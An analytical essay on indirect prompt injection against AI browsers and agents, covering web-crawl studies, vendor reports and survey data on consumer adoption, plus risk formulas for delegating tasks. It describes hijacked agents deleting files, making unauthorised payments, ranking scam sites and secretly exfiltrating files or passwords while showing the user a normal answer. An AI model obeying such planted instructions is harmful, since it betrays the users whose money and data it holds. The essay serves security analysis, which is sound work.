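All these attackers were researchers. To find out what other people were doing, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Google's staff looked for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI", had Gemini judge the intent behind each match, and checked the results by hand. Many of the matches were articles about prompt injection.

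Most of the real instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, or efforts to keep AI tools away from a site. One site owner tried to lure agents to a page of text that never finished loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data, and some told the agent to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google thought the file-deletion instructions were unlikely to work, and it found no significant use of the advanced theft techniques researchers had published in 2025.

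Google's most widely reported figure is a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026, but the company did not publish the number of pages behind it. If the starting number was small, a few people's experiments could account for much of the rise. Google attributed most of what it found to individual website owners who seemed to be running experiments or pranks.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl and confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. The most common template in the study's full collection, with 3,504 instances, was an instruction for the AI to return random numbers.

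Site operators wrote roughly four-fifths of the instructions in that crawl. Only 220 of the 12,075 were in comments or other posts by users, the route Brave used on Reddit. About 45% were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends along with a page. An agent that works from screenshots or the page's structure would not normally read these headers.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested the instructions on 13 models in 5,200 trials, asking each model to summarise a page. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the text kept its markup, which helps a model identify where each piece comes from, compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The instructions people had posted were therefore mostly weak as well as rare. Summarising a page is also an easier test than carrying out a task in a logged-in account, where an attack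 that works one time in a hundred could do serious harm.

Both searches depended on familiar wording, so they would not reliably find a product review that politely asks shopping assistants to add a warranty. They also left out the places Zenity used, because emails and calendar invitations are private and Common Crawl does not contain most social media. Attacks that copied Zenity's methods would be unlikely to appear in either count.

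In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published 12 cases from its own monitoring. Several involved money, including a site with hidden text that instructed an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Others were meant to make the agent buy running shoes, donate to the site's owner or subscribe to a paid plan. An AI browser with access to a payment account could in principle make any of these payments.

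A page selling military-style glasses contained 24 hidden attempts to make an automated advertising reviewer approve a scam. A personal website included a message to recruitment software saying that its owner was extremely qualified. Another instruction was to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Of Unit 42's detections, 28.6% were attempts to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% were instructions to destroy data and 6.2% involved unauthorised payments.

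Unit 42 concluded that criminals were "actively" using the technique as a weapon, while Google saw mostly amateurs. The two descriptions fit much the same evidence. Unit 42 rates each case by the harm it would cause if it worked, so a hidden instruction telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent would follow it. Unit 42 acknowledges that it has little ability to tell which attempts succeed. Its parent company also sells products that block pages containing such instructions.

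Two campaigns described by the security company Zscaler look more like organised crime. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the attackers pushed their sites up the search results so agents would find them. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and contained instructions for coding agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a licence key. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for agents to rank it first.

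Zscaler ran its own agent on these sites with 26 different models, and four made the $3 payment. Two classified the fake DeBank site as genuine, but none did when Zscaler gave them the real site for comparison. Browsers might gain similar protection by checking an unfamiliar shop or bank against a known address.

Forcepoint, another security company, found ten more live examples of prompt injection, whose aims included financial fraud and stealing access keys. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani says the impact depends on the AI's privileges and calls a browser assistant that can only summarise "low-risk".

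### Why no victims have appeared

Neither these researchers nor the accounts of the Zenity and LayerX demonstrations identify a consumer who lost money or data through a hijacked AI browser. *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*, from PointGuard AI, another security vendor, notes that Zenity's research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

Incident databases can make researchers' conference demonstrations look like attacks on consumers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. Its entry *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) describes the flaws Zenity demonstrated as "causing significant harm" to users, although the victims were the researchers' own test accounts or willing participants in a demonstration. The monitor's entry on LayerX's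 game, *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), more accurately refers to potential harm.

Working defences explain part of the gap between demonstrations and crimes. The crude instructions that people post on web pages fail on most models most of the time, and a criminal who tried them would probably give up. But defences can't explain the whole gap, because Zenity broke into all five products using only emails, invitations, links and comments. Anthropic and OpenAI also left some of those weaknesses unfixed for months after Zenity reported them.

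The small number of people using AI browsers would discourage criminals even where the defences fail. Google points out that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that hijacked AI systems have often been too unreliable to carry out a malicious action. A criminal who plants a trap on a web page earns nothing until someone's agent visits it while logged in to something valuable. Claude's extension has three million users, more than Comet had paying customers in August 2025, but not all of them will let the agent into their email, whereas a phishing message can reach anyone with an inbox.

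Criminals also have easier or richer targets. The fake programming site in Zscaler's report tried to cheat human developers as well as their agents, so its owners did not depend on prompt injection. Zenity describes a campaign that used "skills", packages that teach an AI agent a new task. The attackers copied legitimate skills, waited until the copies had a clean record, and then added hidden instructions to search developers' machines for passwords and access keys. The affected family of skills had well over a million total installations before Vercel and GitHub removed the listings. Criminals evidently know how to turn AI agents against their users, and here they chose developers, whose computers often hold the keys to a company's systems.

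Poor reporting is the hardest explanation to assess. In Zenity's attack on Comet, the agent stole files while giving the user the expected answer, so the victim had no reason to be suspicious. Someone who later found a strange payment would probably report card fraud, and the bank would have no obvious reason to ask which browser had made it. Browser makers can examine their own records but have little incentive to publish what they find. Individual thefts could easily have gone unnoticed, but a large campaign would be harder to miss because many users of the same browser would lose accounts or money at once.

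The best explanation for the lack of known victims is therefore that AI browsers have few users and criminals have easier targets, neither of which is permanent. Defences that stop careless attackers also help. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more capable and criminals are using AI to automate their work.

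## Whether fear of attack kept consumers away

Fear of attack kept consumers away only if some people would have used AI browsers had they not been afraid. Many people tell pollsters that they worry about AI acting for them, and few people use AI browsers, but these two facts alone don't show that the worry explains the low use. Someone may distrust an agent with their bank card and also have no errand they want it to do, so they wouldn't use it even if its makers removed the danger.

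### How ChatGPT agent lost its users

Four million paying ChatGPT customers used ChatGPT agent each week at its peak, around its launch in July 2025, according to a person with knowledge of the project cited by the technology news site The Information. That was about 11% of the 35 million people who then paid for ChatGPT, and 0.6% of the 680 million who used it each week. A few months later, fewer than one million paying customers used the agent each week. OpenAI also halved its forecast for 2025 revenue from selling agents, to $1.4 billion.

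The same source blamed uncertainty about what a general-purpose browser agent was for. The Information describes this as part of a wider problem, because many ChatGPT users don't realise that it can look at a photo of a dying plant and suggest how to revive it. Hardly anyone would avoid that feature for fear of hackers, so people can overlook useful features without being afraid of them.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* says some customers didn't know the agent existed, and that problems with speed, reliability and cybersecurity "didn't help". Security is one of three secondary reasons in this account, which gives no figure for how many users left because of it.

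The timing doesn't support the fear explanation either. Sam Altman warned about the agent on the day it came out, so usage peaked while the warning was fresh. Brave's first attack became public a month later and targeted a different company's browser. Users may have left because of what they then read, or because they had tried a new feature once and found no further use for it. The only usage figures are the peak and one later number, so nobody can tell when most of them stopped.

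### Why OpenAI closed Atlas

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August. The browser lasted 292 days and ran only on Macs. James Sun of OpenAI thanked its users for taking "a leap of faith on a new browser", in a post reproduced in Privacy Guides' *OpenAI's AI Atlas Browser Discontinued After Less Than a Year* (2026).

When people on X questioned the decision, Sun said that asking people to change browsers had proved much harder than adding features to the browser they already had, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*. He also said that building a browser was not one of the company's strengths, which were its models and agents. OpenAI's support page, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, does not cite security as a reason for the closure. It mentions security only to explain why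 people should not keep using a browser that may stop receiving updates.

OpenAI's later decisions fit Sun's explanation better than the idea that it closed Atlas because customers feared an agent in their accounts. If that fear had been the reason, OpenAI probably wouldn't have moved the agent into its main app, ChatGPT for desktop, whose new browser supports account logins, password managers and autofill. Android Authority adds that ChatGPT's Work mode gained a browser in the cloud and that Chrome gained a ChatGPT side chat. A company that wants customers to move to a replacement product has reason to keep quiet about security, but OpenAI had already conceded in public that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

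Company strategy is another possible explanation. Built In's *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* describes a plan from before the announcement to combine ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and Atlas in one desktop "superapp". Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had reportedly told staff that "side quests" were distracting the company while Anthropic grew more popular. Atlas might have disappeared as a separate product even if more people had used it.

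*OpenAI用1年时间证明，你并不用为AI换浏览器* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), also leaves security out of its explanation of why few people switched to AI browsers. It first cites the effort of moving bookmarks, passwords, extensions and payment details to a new browser, whereas adding an AI extension to Chrome takes two clicks. It then points out that most AI browsers were made for desktop computers, although much browsing happens on phones. Its third reason is that Google and Microsoft copied the newcomers' main features within months. Chrome kept about two-thirds of the world market throughout the year, while all the AI browsers together had less than 1%.

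Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026) gives security a larger role. The French technology site says Comet reached third place in the US App Store when its iPhone version came out in March 2026. It then describes the attacks that Zenity and LayerX had found, and a federal court order of 11 March that made Perplexity switch off automated purchases on Amazon. It concludes that Comet never regained its momentum with the public.

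That sequence is consistent with fear keeping consumers away, but it doesn't show that fear was the cause. The court order removed a use that shoppers might have wanted, whether or not they had heard of any attack. A high app store ranking also reflects a burst of downloads, which usually fades after a launch. LayerX had found CometJacking in 2025, so at least some of the bad news was already old when so many people were downloading Comet.

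The effort of changing browsers can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT agent required no new browser and still lost at least three-quarters of its weekly users. Users' uncertainty about what it was for fits that case better. Sun and GeekPark agree on the explanation for Atlas, but both rely on judgement rather than a survey of people who left.

### Agents that gained users

In August 2025, only paying customers could use Perplexity's browser, Comet. It later reached around ten million users a month, more than any other AI browser, according to GeekPark. Comet grew during the same year that researchers repeatedly broke into it. But Perplexity had also made it free, which would attract users even if the attacks put some people off. The growth shows that fear of attack did not stop Comet from gaining users, but it might have gained more without that fear.

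Claude in Chrome's three million users are harder to interpret, because a single count doesn't measure growth and includes people who installed the extension but rarely let it act. Anthropic's customers could use the extension without leaving Chrome, so they avoided the main obstacle Sun described.

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what people do with such an agent, using Perplexity's own records of hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with Comet and its assistant. Personal use made up 55% of requests to the agent, professional use 30% and education 16%. Courses and shopping for goods were the two largest of the study's narrower categories, together making up 22% of requests. Some users evidently wanted help with shopping, although a request to compare coffee grinders would count as shopping even if the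 user paid in person.

People who had adopted Comet early, and those in digital technology, finance, marketing and academia, were more likely to use its agent. Many of them were probably more likely than the average consumer to have heard about the attacks. Their use of the agent is only weak evidence that fear wasn't the main obstacle, because they also have more work that an agent can do, which could outweigh a real worry. The study also covers only people who had chosen Comet, so it can't show why others hadn't.

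OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, spread quickly in early 2026 despite public warnings about its security. According to The Decoder, it collected 68,000 stars on GitHub within a few weeks. Developers use stars to bookmark or endorse a project, so the number doesn't show how many people use OpenClaw. TBPN Digest's *Andreessen Horowitz's Olivia Moore on top 100 consumer AI apps* (2026) gives a better indication, reporting that OpenClaw would have ranked 30th in the investment firm's list of popular consumer AI products.

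That list, Moore's *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (2026), ranks products by web traffic and mobile use. These measures miss much of the use of desktop software and of features inside other products. According to GeekPark, Andreessen Horowitz left AI browsers out because they didn't show up in ordinary traffic statistics. Low market share is therefore better evidence that people haven't switched browsers than that they don't use agents, since someone who uses Auto Browse in Chrome is still counted as a Chrome user.

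OpenAI's newer agents had passed ChatGPT agent's peak usage by July 2026. Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than ten million weekly users less than two weeks after Work's launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). ChatGPT Work can carry out tasks across a person's files and apps, including Slack and Google Drive, and can operate desktop software, so it needs the kind of access that made the earlier products dangerous.

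This total is OpenAI's own estimate, and it doesn't separate household errands from paid work. Codex alone had about eight million weekly users by mid-July, and only a little over a million used it for something other than software development. OpenAI had also repeatedly reset its usage limits to encourage people to use the agents more. The ten million users therefore show that an unsolved security problem need not prevent rapid growth when people know what an agent is for, but they don't show that consumers have overcome their fear of AI browsers.

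*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex's usage data, offers a reason why programmers adopted agents first. AI output in software development is valuable and comparatively easy to check. A programmer can run the new code and see whether it works, but a shopper has to repeat much of the search to know whether an agent chose the best grinder. OpenAI's own employees face few obstacles because they have no usage limits and share advice about what the agents can do. OpenAI says that nearly all of them use its agents every day. They presumably know the risks well, but they also work for the company that makes the tools, so their use of agents is weak evidence about households.

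Cost also limits the market. Only 4.5% of US consumers had an active paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August 2026, according to Andreessen Horowitz figures in NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger*. Most people therefore could not use an agent sold only to subscribers, regardless of any security concerns.

### What people say they would allow

YouGov and similar pollsters deserve more weight here than companies that sell fraud protection. In December 2025, YouGov asked British adults which tasks they would never trust AI with, and in June 2026 it asked Americans what they would let AI do unsupervised.

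Companies with something to sell paid for most of the other surveys. The Paypers, a payments news site, covers one by SEON, which provides fraud prevention. Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* reports on one by Okta, and IT-Online on one by Signicat, both of which sell identity checks. Russell's *Survey*, in the trade publication Chain Store Age, gives results from Riskified, another fraud prevention company. *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* comes from Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, and ConsumerAffairs describes a survey by Croud, a media and marketing agency.

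| Survey | Who answered | What AI would do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2025 | 1,187 UK adults | act without approval for each action | 72% would never trust it |
| YouGov, June 2026 | 1,126 US adult citizens | handle calls and messages without human oversight | 28% definitely or probably willing |
| SEON, October 2026, in The Paypers | 2,026 US adults | use card details for a purchase the user requested | 50% uncomfortable |
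| Okta, 2026, in Help Net Security | North American consumers | make final decisions and act, or handle routine tasks | 37% ready |
| Signicat, in IT-Online | European consumers | make purchases | 69% uncomfortable |
| Forrester, April | online adults in the US, UK and Canada | buy and pay on its own, even within preset limits | about 75% uncomfortable |
| Riskified, in Russell | 2,000 US and UK adults aged 18 to 64 | make purchases | 55% uncomfortable |
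| Croud, in ConsumerAffairs | over 2,000 US consumers | buy something without approval for that purchase | 69% would allow it |

Croud's and Forrester's results don't necessarily conflict, because the same person could count as willing in one survey and unwilling in the other. Croud's survey counts people as willing if they would let AI make even one kind of purchase, such as reordering washing powder. Asked about AI buying and paying on its own in general, the same person may think of a laptop or a plane ticket and say no. Croud's respondents were most comfortable with groceries and household essentials, and Forrester also found that the few people open to automatic payment mostly had routine or cheap purchases in mind.

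Wording doesn't explain the whole gap. Signicat asked about a low-value purchase, and only 19% would trust AI to make one. Only 8% would trust it with an expensive purchase. Europeans may be more cautious than Americans, or the samples may differ in other ways. IT-Online gives no sample size for Signicat's survey, and ConsumerAffairs notes that Croud published neither detailed field dates nor a margin of error.

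The findings suit their sponsors' interests. Companies that sell identity checks and fraud protection report that consumers are uneasy and want safeguards, while the marketing agency, whose clients want to sell through AI, reports that consumers are ready to buy. A sponsor can get a convenient result without inventing answers, by choosing which question to ask and which number to put first. YouGov's results are closer to those of the security companies, which suggests that the reluctance is real.

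People's answers also depended on how much control they would keep. In Okta's survey, willingness rose above 50% for most tasks when people could approve or undo an action. Half of SEON's respondents were uncomfortable with the idea of an agent completing a purchase they had asked for, compared with three-quarters in Forrester's survey about payment without the user. Those two surveys used different samples, but the Okta figures come from one survey and point the same way.

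YouGov's British article gives two different figures for the share who trust AI to make decisions or take actions. The figure is 18% in the key findings but 14% in the detailed results, where 1% trust it a lot and 13% trust it somewhat.

Surveys disagree even more about how many people already use agents. In SEON's survey, 68% of US adults used one at least weekly for a personal task. EY (2026) found that 16% of people across 23 markets had used AI that acts on their behalf in the previous six months, and Chain Store Age's *Consumers increasingly use AI agents; mistrust remains* reports that 19% of people use agents to deal with brands. Andreessen Horowitz estimates that only about half of US consumers use AI at all, so many of SEON's respondents were probably counting chatbots or voice assistants as agents. Their answers don't show how many people use AI browsers or how those users feel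 about them.

### Attackers, mistakes and loss of control

People who say they don't trust an agent may worry that a criminal will hijack it or that it will buy the wrong product, or they may dislike the idea of a company reading their email. Better defences against prompt injection would directly address only the fear of hijacking.

SEON came closest to asking about fear of attack. When respondents chose their main fraud concern, 20% named a scammer getting into the agent or the user's accounts, and another 20% named the agent sharing personal or financial information without permission. The first answer describes an attacker, but this could include a criminal using a stolen password. The second could describe the result of an injected instruction or an ordinary mistake by the agent. Because SEON asked specifically about fraud, the answers don't show whether people worry more about fraud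 than about bad purchases.

Forrester found four main concerns about automatic payment: loss of control, errors and liability, distrust of the agent's decisions, and data security and privacy. The first three can arise without an attacker. Ping Identity, another company that sells identity checks, found that 71% of consumers worried an agent might misrepresent their personality or values, according to Biometric Update's *Consumer trust in autonomous agents sinks following security incidents*. Most of them were presumably worried about something like an embarrassing email rather than a stolen password.

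Errors ranked above weaker data security in a related survey of perceived risks, though it covered AI that financial companies use, not a consumer's own agent. In Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026), 45% of Americans chose errors as one of the biggest risks, 41% chose job losses and 36% chose weaker data security.

Security came first in EY's survey, but EY still concluded that adoption "outpaces fear". EY advises companies that are adopting AI, so this finding is good for its business. The survey also covered many technologies. In EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), 30% of respondents would prefer a home security system that locks the doors and alerts the authorities by itself, while 21% were open to an assistant that books doctor's appointments. Respondents who feared hackers may have been thinking of door locks more than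 browsers.

Privacy worries are more common than worries about hijacking, at least as surveys have asked about them. *New Shift AI Consumer Survey Finds AI Adoption Is Surging* (2026), which covers a survey for the browser maker Shift, reports that 81% of respondents were concerned about AI systems accessing personal data or private conversations, while 44% worried about unauthorised AI actions. PPC Land gives the sample as 1,448 people in the United States. An AI browser sends page contents to its maker's model even when nobody is attacking it, so many of the 81% would still object to one that could not be hijacked.

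The safeguards people ask for aren't specific to attacks either. Human support when something goes wrong would increase trust for 50% of SEON's respondents, and the ability to reverse mistakes would do so for 42%. In Signicat's survey, 39% said that keeping final approval would make them more comfortable with AI opening a financial product for them. A refund or an approval step would help someone whose agent mistakenly ordered two grinders. But nobody can reverse the theft of an email once an attacker has read it, so people worried about data theft would need more than the ability to reverse mistakes.

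AI agents also rarely came to mind first when Americans thought about AI. In a February survey of 5,119 US adults by Pew Research Center (2026), fewer than 0.5% named them. People can know about agents without naming them first, but the result makes it doubtful that most Americans had considered an AI browser and rejected it because of prompt injection. Pew did find a broader worry, with most people expecting AI to put their personal information at risk.

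### A headline about sinking trust

Biometric Update, a trade news site, presents Ping Identity's 2026 survey as evidence that security incidents have reduced trust in autonomous agents, writing that people are "spooked" and that examples of AI going rogue are suddenly everywhere. The survey's closest result is about trust in organisations rather than agents. The share of consumers who fully trust organisations to manage their identity data fell from 17% in 2025 to 12% in 2026.

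That question covers every bank, shop and government office that holds someone's name and date of birth. A person might lose trust in these organizations after an ordinary data breach without having any opinion about agents. The article also mentions no question about whether people had heard of an incident involving an agent, so "following" in the headline is the writer's interpretation of the timing.

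Ping has previously compared editions of its survey that used different methods. Ping Identity's *New study finds 89% of consumers are concerned about AI* (2024) used the research firm Vanson Bourne to interview 8,000 people in six countries. The next edition, *With only 23% confident in spotting scams, consumers crave stronger security* (2025), used Talker Research to survey 10,500 people in 11 countries, including India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. Both include comparisons with the year before. A fall between 2025 and 2026 would be convincing only if the two samples matched.

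In the September 2024 survey, months before Operator came out, 89% of respondents were already concerned about how AI might affect the security of their identity. Attacks on AI browsers may have added to this concern, but they can't have started it.

Ping's figures on agents also seem inconsistent. Only 5% of consumers said they were comfortable with AI taking action with their approval, and only 3% with routine transactions without final approval. Yet 42% would let an agent spend up to $100, and just 22% would allow no financial transactions at all. The low figures make more sense if respondents had to choose one preferred role for AI. In that case, the 56% who chose low-stakes support and the 29% who chose recommendations would have left few people to choose anything else. The four answers add up to 93%, which is consistent with a single-choice question. Someone who chose recommendations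 might still let an agent buy a £10 phone charger.

The results for India show the same difficulty. According to CIOL's *Can Enterprises Trust AI Agents With Autonomous Access?*, 70% of Indian consumers would let AI make decisions, while 3% accepted actions without final approval. But 73% would let an agent read their email if it saved them five hours a week. Such an agent could read the kind of login code that Brave's attack stole. People may be cautious about the word "autonomous" and still agree to risky access in exchange for a benefit.

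### What would show that fear was the cause

People often use tools they don't fully trust. A survey in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 27% of Americans use AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole.

General AI use also rose during the months when researchers published their first attacks on Comet and Atlas. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that the share of US adults who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 42% in August and 38% in November. News of the attacks evidently didn't turn the public away from AI as a whole. It could still have discouraged people from the much riskier step of giving AI access to their accounts, which NORC's question doesn't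 cover.

YouGov's American poll shows a strong connection between trust and use. Among people who used AI tools at least daily, 52% would let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight, compared with 8% of those who never used them. Fear may have kept non-users from trying AI. But regular users may have lost their fear through experience, or both groups may be acting on how useful they expect AI to be. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

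Usage records from before and after a disclosure would be more informative, provided that the comparison allowed for other changes. Comet became free, for example, which would hide any loss of nervous users in a count of total users. A researcher could instead compare two kinds of errand among the same users, those inside email accounts and those on public pages. If *ΔE* is the percentage change in email errands after the disclosure and *ΔP* is the change in public errands, an estimate of the effect would be:

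effect = *ΔE* − *ΔP*.

Suppose Comet users gave the browser 30% fewer email tasks in the month after Brave's report of 20 August 2025, but only 5% fewer tasks on public web pages. The larger fall in email tasks would suggest that the news made people more careful with their inboxes. If both fell by 30%, a general loss of interest would be a more likely explanation. This comparison works only if both kinds of task would otherwise have changed at the same rate, and it leaves out people who heard the news and never installed Comet.

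Perplexity is well placed to check whether people used Comet differently after security flaws were disclosed. Yang and colleagues have already sorted Comet requests into 90 tasks, and weekly counts of those tasks could span several disclosures. Atlas would be a poor choice because demonstrations of attacks on it began on its launch day, leaving no earlier period for comparison. Zenity's attack on Atlas became public only four days before the browser closed.

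An experiment could establish cause more directly. A company could randomly show new users one of several accurate warnings and record who connected an inbox, who used the agent logged out and who gave up. Every user should see a warning, but some warnings could give more detail or include a demonstration. If the users who saw the most vivid warning used the agent less, the difference would measure how much fear of attack affects behaviour.

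Researchers could also ask people who stopped using an agent why they stopped, ideally before mentioning security. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) offers a method they could adapt. It observed 31 people trying tasks with Operator or Manus, another commercial agent, and then interviewed them. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had experience with this type of agent. F-Secure (2026), a security company that surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, warns that what people say about trust can differ greatly from what they do, so interviews alone wouldn't settle the matter.

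The usage figures and surveys include no such before-and-after comparison, experiment or survey of people who quit. The closest thing to an explanation of why people left comes from The Information's source, but this is one insider's judgement about millions of customers. The evidence does not establish that fear of attack caused the low use of AI browsers. There is better evidence for the effort of changing browsers and uncertainty about what agents are for, and both would have held back even a perfectly secure product.

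Fear more plausibly affects what people let an agent do once they have one. Forrester found that many consumers would let an agent compare products and some would let it fill a basket, but most would not let it pay. Someone who asks Comet to choose a grinder but pays without its help for fear of fraud still counts as an active user in Perplexity's statistics.

Security concerns could also have reduced use among people who never thought about security. ChatGPT agent's precautions, such as asking before a purchase, made it slower and less capable, and someone who gave up on it because it kept stopping would probably complain about inconvenience. Companies that followed Gartner's advice to block AI browsers would also have kept some employees from discovering a tool at work that they might have used at home. A survey that asked people whether they were afraid would miss both effects.

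## Whether an unsolved attack limits what people can safely delegate

Which tasks people can sensibly delegate to an AI browser depends on how likely an attack is, how much harm it could do, and how much the user gains from the agent's help. Surveys of unease aren't enough to determine this, because people's fear of a task may not match its danger.

The argument for a limit has three premises. No published defence stops every attack on an agent that can read anything and do anything its user can. Attackers can choose when to attack and practise on their own copy of the browser, whereas the defence has to work every time. And a useful agent needs access to valuable things, such as a card to make purchases or an inbox to send replies. If all three are true, using such an agent always puts something at risk, and people should not delegate tasks where the benefit doesn't justify the possible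 loss.

Arithmetic supports the second premise. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attacks and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one succeeds about 63% of the time. Anyone who knows a person's email address can make 100 attempts by sending 100 messages. These wouldn't be fully independent, because a model that ignores one message will probably ignore a near copy. But an attacker who tests messages beforehand and rewrites the ones that fail may succeed more often than this calculation suggests.

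The third premise is weaker, because an agent can compare coffee grinders without access to any account, and it can buy one with a prepaid card that holds only £60. The argument therefore shows that people need to weigh each task against what it exposes, not that they should avoid AI browsers altogether.

### The expected loss from one task

Let *n* be the number of pages the agent reads during a task, counting each email as a page. Let *q* be the share of those pages that carry an attack, *p* the chance that an attack succeeds, and *L* the loss if it does. The agent meets *n*·*q* attacks on average, and *n*·*q*·*p* of them succeed, so:

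expected loss per task = *n*·*q*·*p*·*L*.

If the task is worth *B* to the user, delegating it pays only when *B* is at least as large as the expected loss. The most the user should leave exposed is therefore:

*L* = *B* / (*n*·*q*·*p*).

*B* is the gain over doing the job some other way. Someone who values their time at $30 an hour and saves ten minutes gains $5. The table shows two cases for a task with 20 pages. All the figures are illustrative.

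| | Attacks are rare and weak | Attacks are common and stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pages with an attack, *q* | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds, *p* | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of a compromise per task | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Expected loss per task if *L* is $2,000 | $0.004 | $4 |
| Chance of at least one compromise in 1,000 tasks | 0.2% | about 86% |
| Largest exposure that a $5 benefit justifies | $2.5 million | $2,500 |

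Someone who delegates 1,000 tasks a year would lose an average of $4 a year in the first case and $4,000 in the second. The cases differ only in *q* and *p*, and nobody has published reliable values of either for people using AI browsers in their own accounts. The value of *q* in the first case is close to the share of public web pages on which Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions, but most of those instructions were harmless and the search left out private email. The value of *p* in the second case is a little lower than the rates Wu and colleagues measured against two commercial agents, neither of which was a consumer browser.

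The estimates are a thousandfold apart, so users can't rely on the formula to judge whether an errand is safe. In the favourable case, it would even justify risking their life savings to save ten minutes. But users have much more control over *L* than over *q* and *p*. They can log out, remove a saved card or set a spending limit, and a £60 cap holds however common attacks are.

The formula also treats a 1-in-500 chance of losing $2,500 as equal to a guaranteed loss of $5. A household that couldn't replace $2,500 would reasonably want a larger benefit before taking that chance.

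### What the average leaves out

The formula uses a fixed *q*, but criminals will plant more attacks as more people use agents. A planted page earns a criminal *V*·*p*·*G* on average, where *V* is the number of visits by agents with access to something worth stealing and *G* is the gain from each success. If the page costs $500 to set up, each success brings in $200, and *p* is 1%, the criminal needs 250 such visits to break even. That takes 2.5 million visitors if one in 10,000 uses such an agent, but only 25,000 if one in 100 does. If *q* is low today, that is partly because few agents are on the web. If AI browsers seem safe enough to become popular, their popularity could raise *q*.

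One attack can also hit many users at once, because everyone with the same browser has the same model. If a million users each have a 1% chance of losing $2,000 in a year, and their risks are independent, about 10,000 people lose a total of $20 million every year, and a bank can plan for that. If a single flaw exposes everyone together, most years have no losses, but about one year in a hundred costs $2 billion. Each user's expected annual loss is $20 in both cases, but a company that promised refunds could go bankrupt in the second.

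Some harms can't sensibly be valued in money. A refund doesn't restore privacy after an attacker has read a medical letter, and an apology may not undo a resignation sent to the chief executive. An inbox also contains messages from friends, relatives and colleagues, who share the risk when its owner gives an agent access but gain nothing from the task.

### Doubt, management and separation

Willison has the broadest doubts. Commenting on the screenshot attack by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, he wrote that he remained "deeply skeptical" of browser agents as a category, partly because such attacks are so easy to demonstrate. His main concern is that *p* is too high, and the later attacks on five leading products support him. But a high *p* alone doesn't rule out every task, and Willison approved of Atlas's logged-out mode, which lowers *L*.

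OpenAI compares prompt injection with scams and social engineering, which people reduce but never eliminate. Fox News reports that the company relies on faster patches, continuous testing and several layers of defence. This approach aims to make successful attacks rare, which could be enough for small purchases. It is less reassuring for an inbox, because a patch released after emails are stolen only prevents later thefts.

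A third group of researchers tries to make some tasks safe by separating untrusted text from the agent's power to act. Iqbal assumes that an attacker can get the model to follow any instruction it reads, so he restricts what a compromised agent can do. Because browser controls are designed for human users, he wants ordinary code to take over some of the checking when an agent is in control.

Separation is the best answer to the claim that no defence can be complete, because its protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But it covers only part of the problem. Iqbal's design assumes an honest site owner, doesn't address attacks that span several pages, and leaves some decisions to the user, who may approve the wrong thing. Untrusted content masking offers a stronger guarantee, but only for tasks that need just a number or a yes-or-no answer from strangers' text, which rules out requests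 like "Read my email and deal with it".

### Phishing, card fraud and early online shopping

People kept using email after phishing became common, and they shopped online even though criminals stole card numbers, so a technology can succeed while an attack on it remains unsolved. These examples are weaker evidence that an agent with access to everything is an acceptable risk.

Phishing and prompt injection both use persuasive text, and neither has a complete remedy. But a phisher usually can't test a message on the victim first, while someone attacking an AI browser can install the same browser and revise the message until it works. People also differ in what they notice, so one employee may spot a phishing email that fools another and warn the rest. Agents built on the same model are more likely to fall for the same attack. A phishing victim also sees the message, whereas someone who delegates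 a task to an agent may see nothing until the agent has finished.

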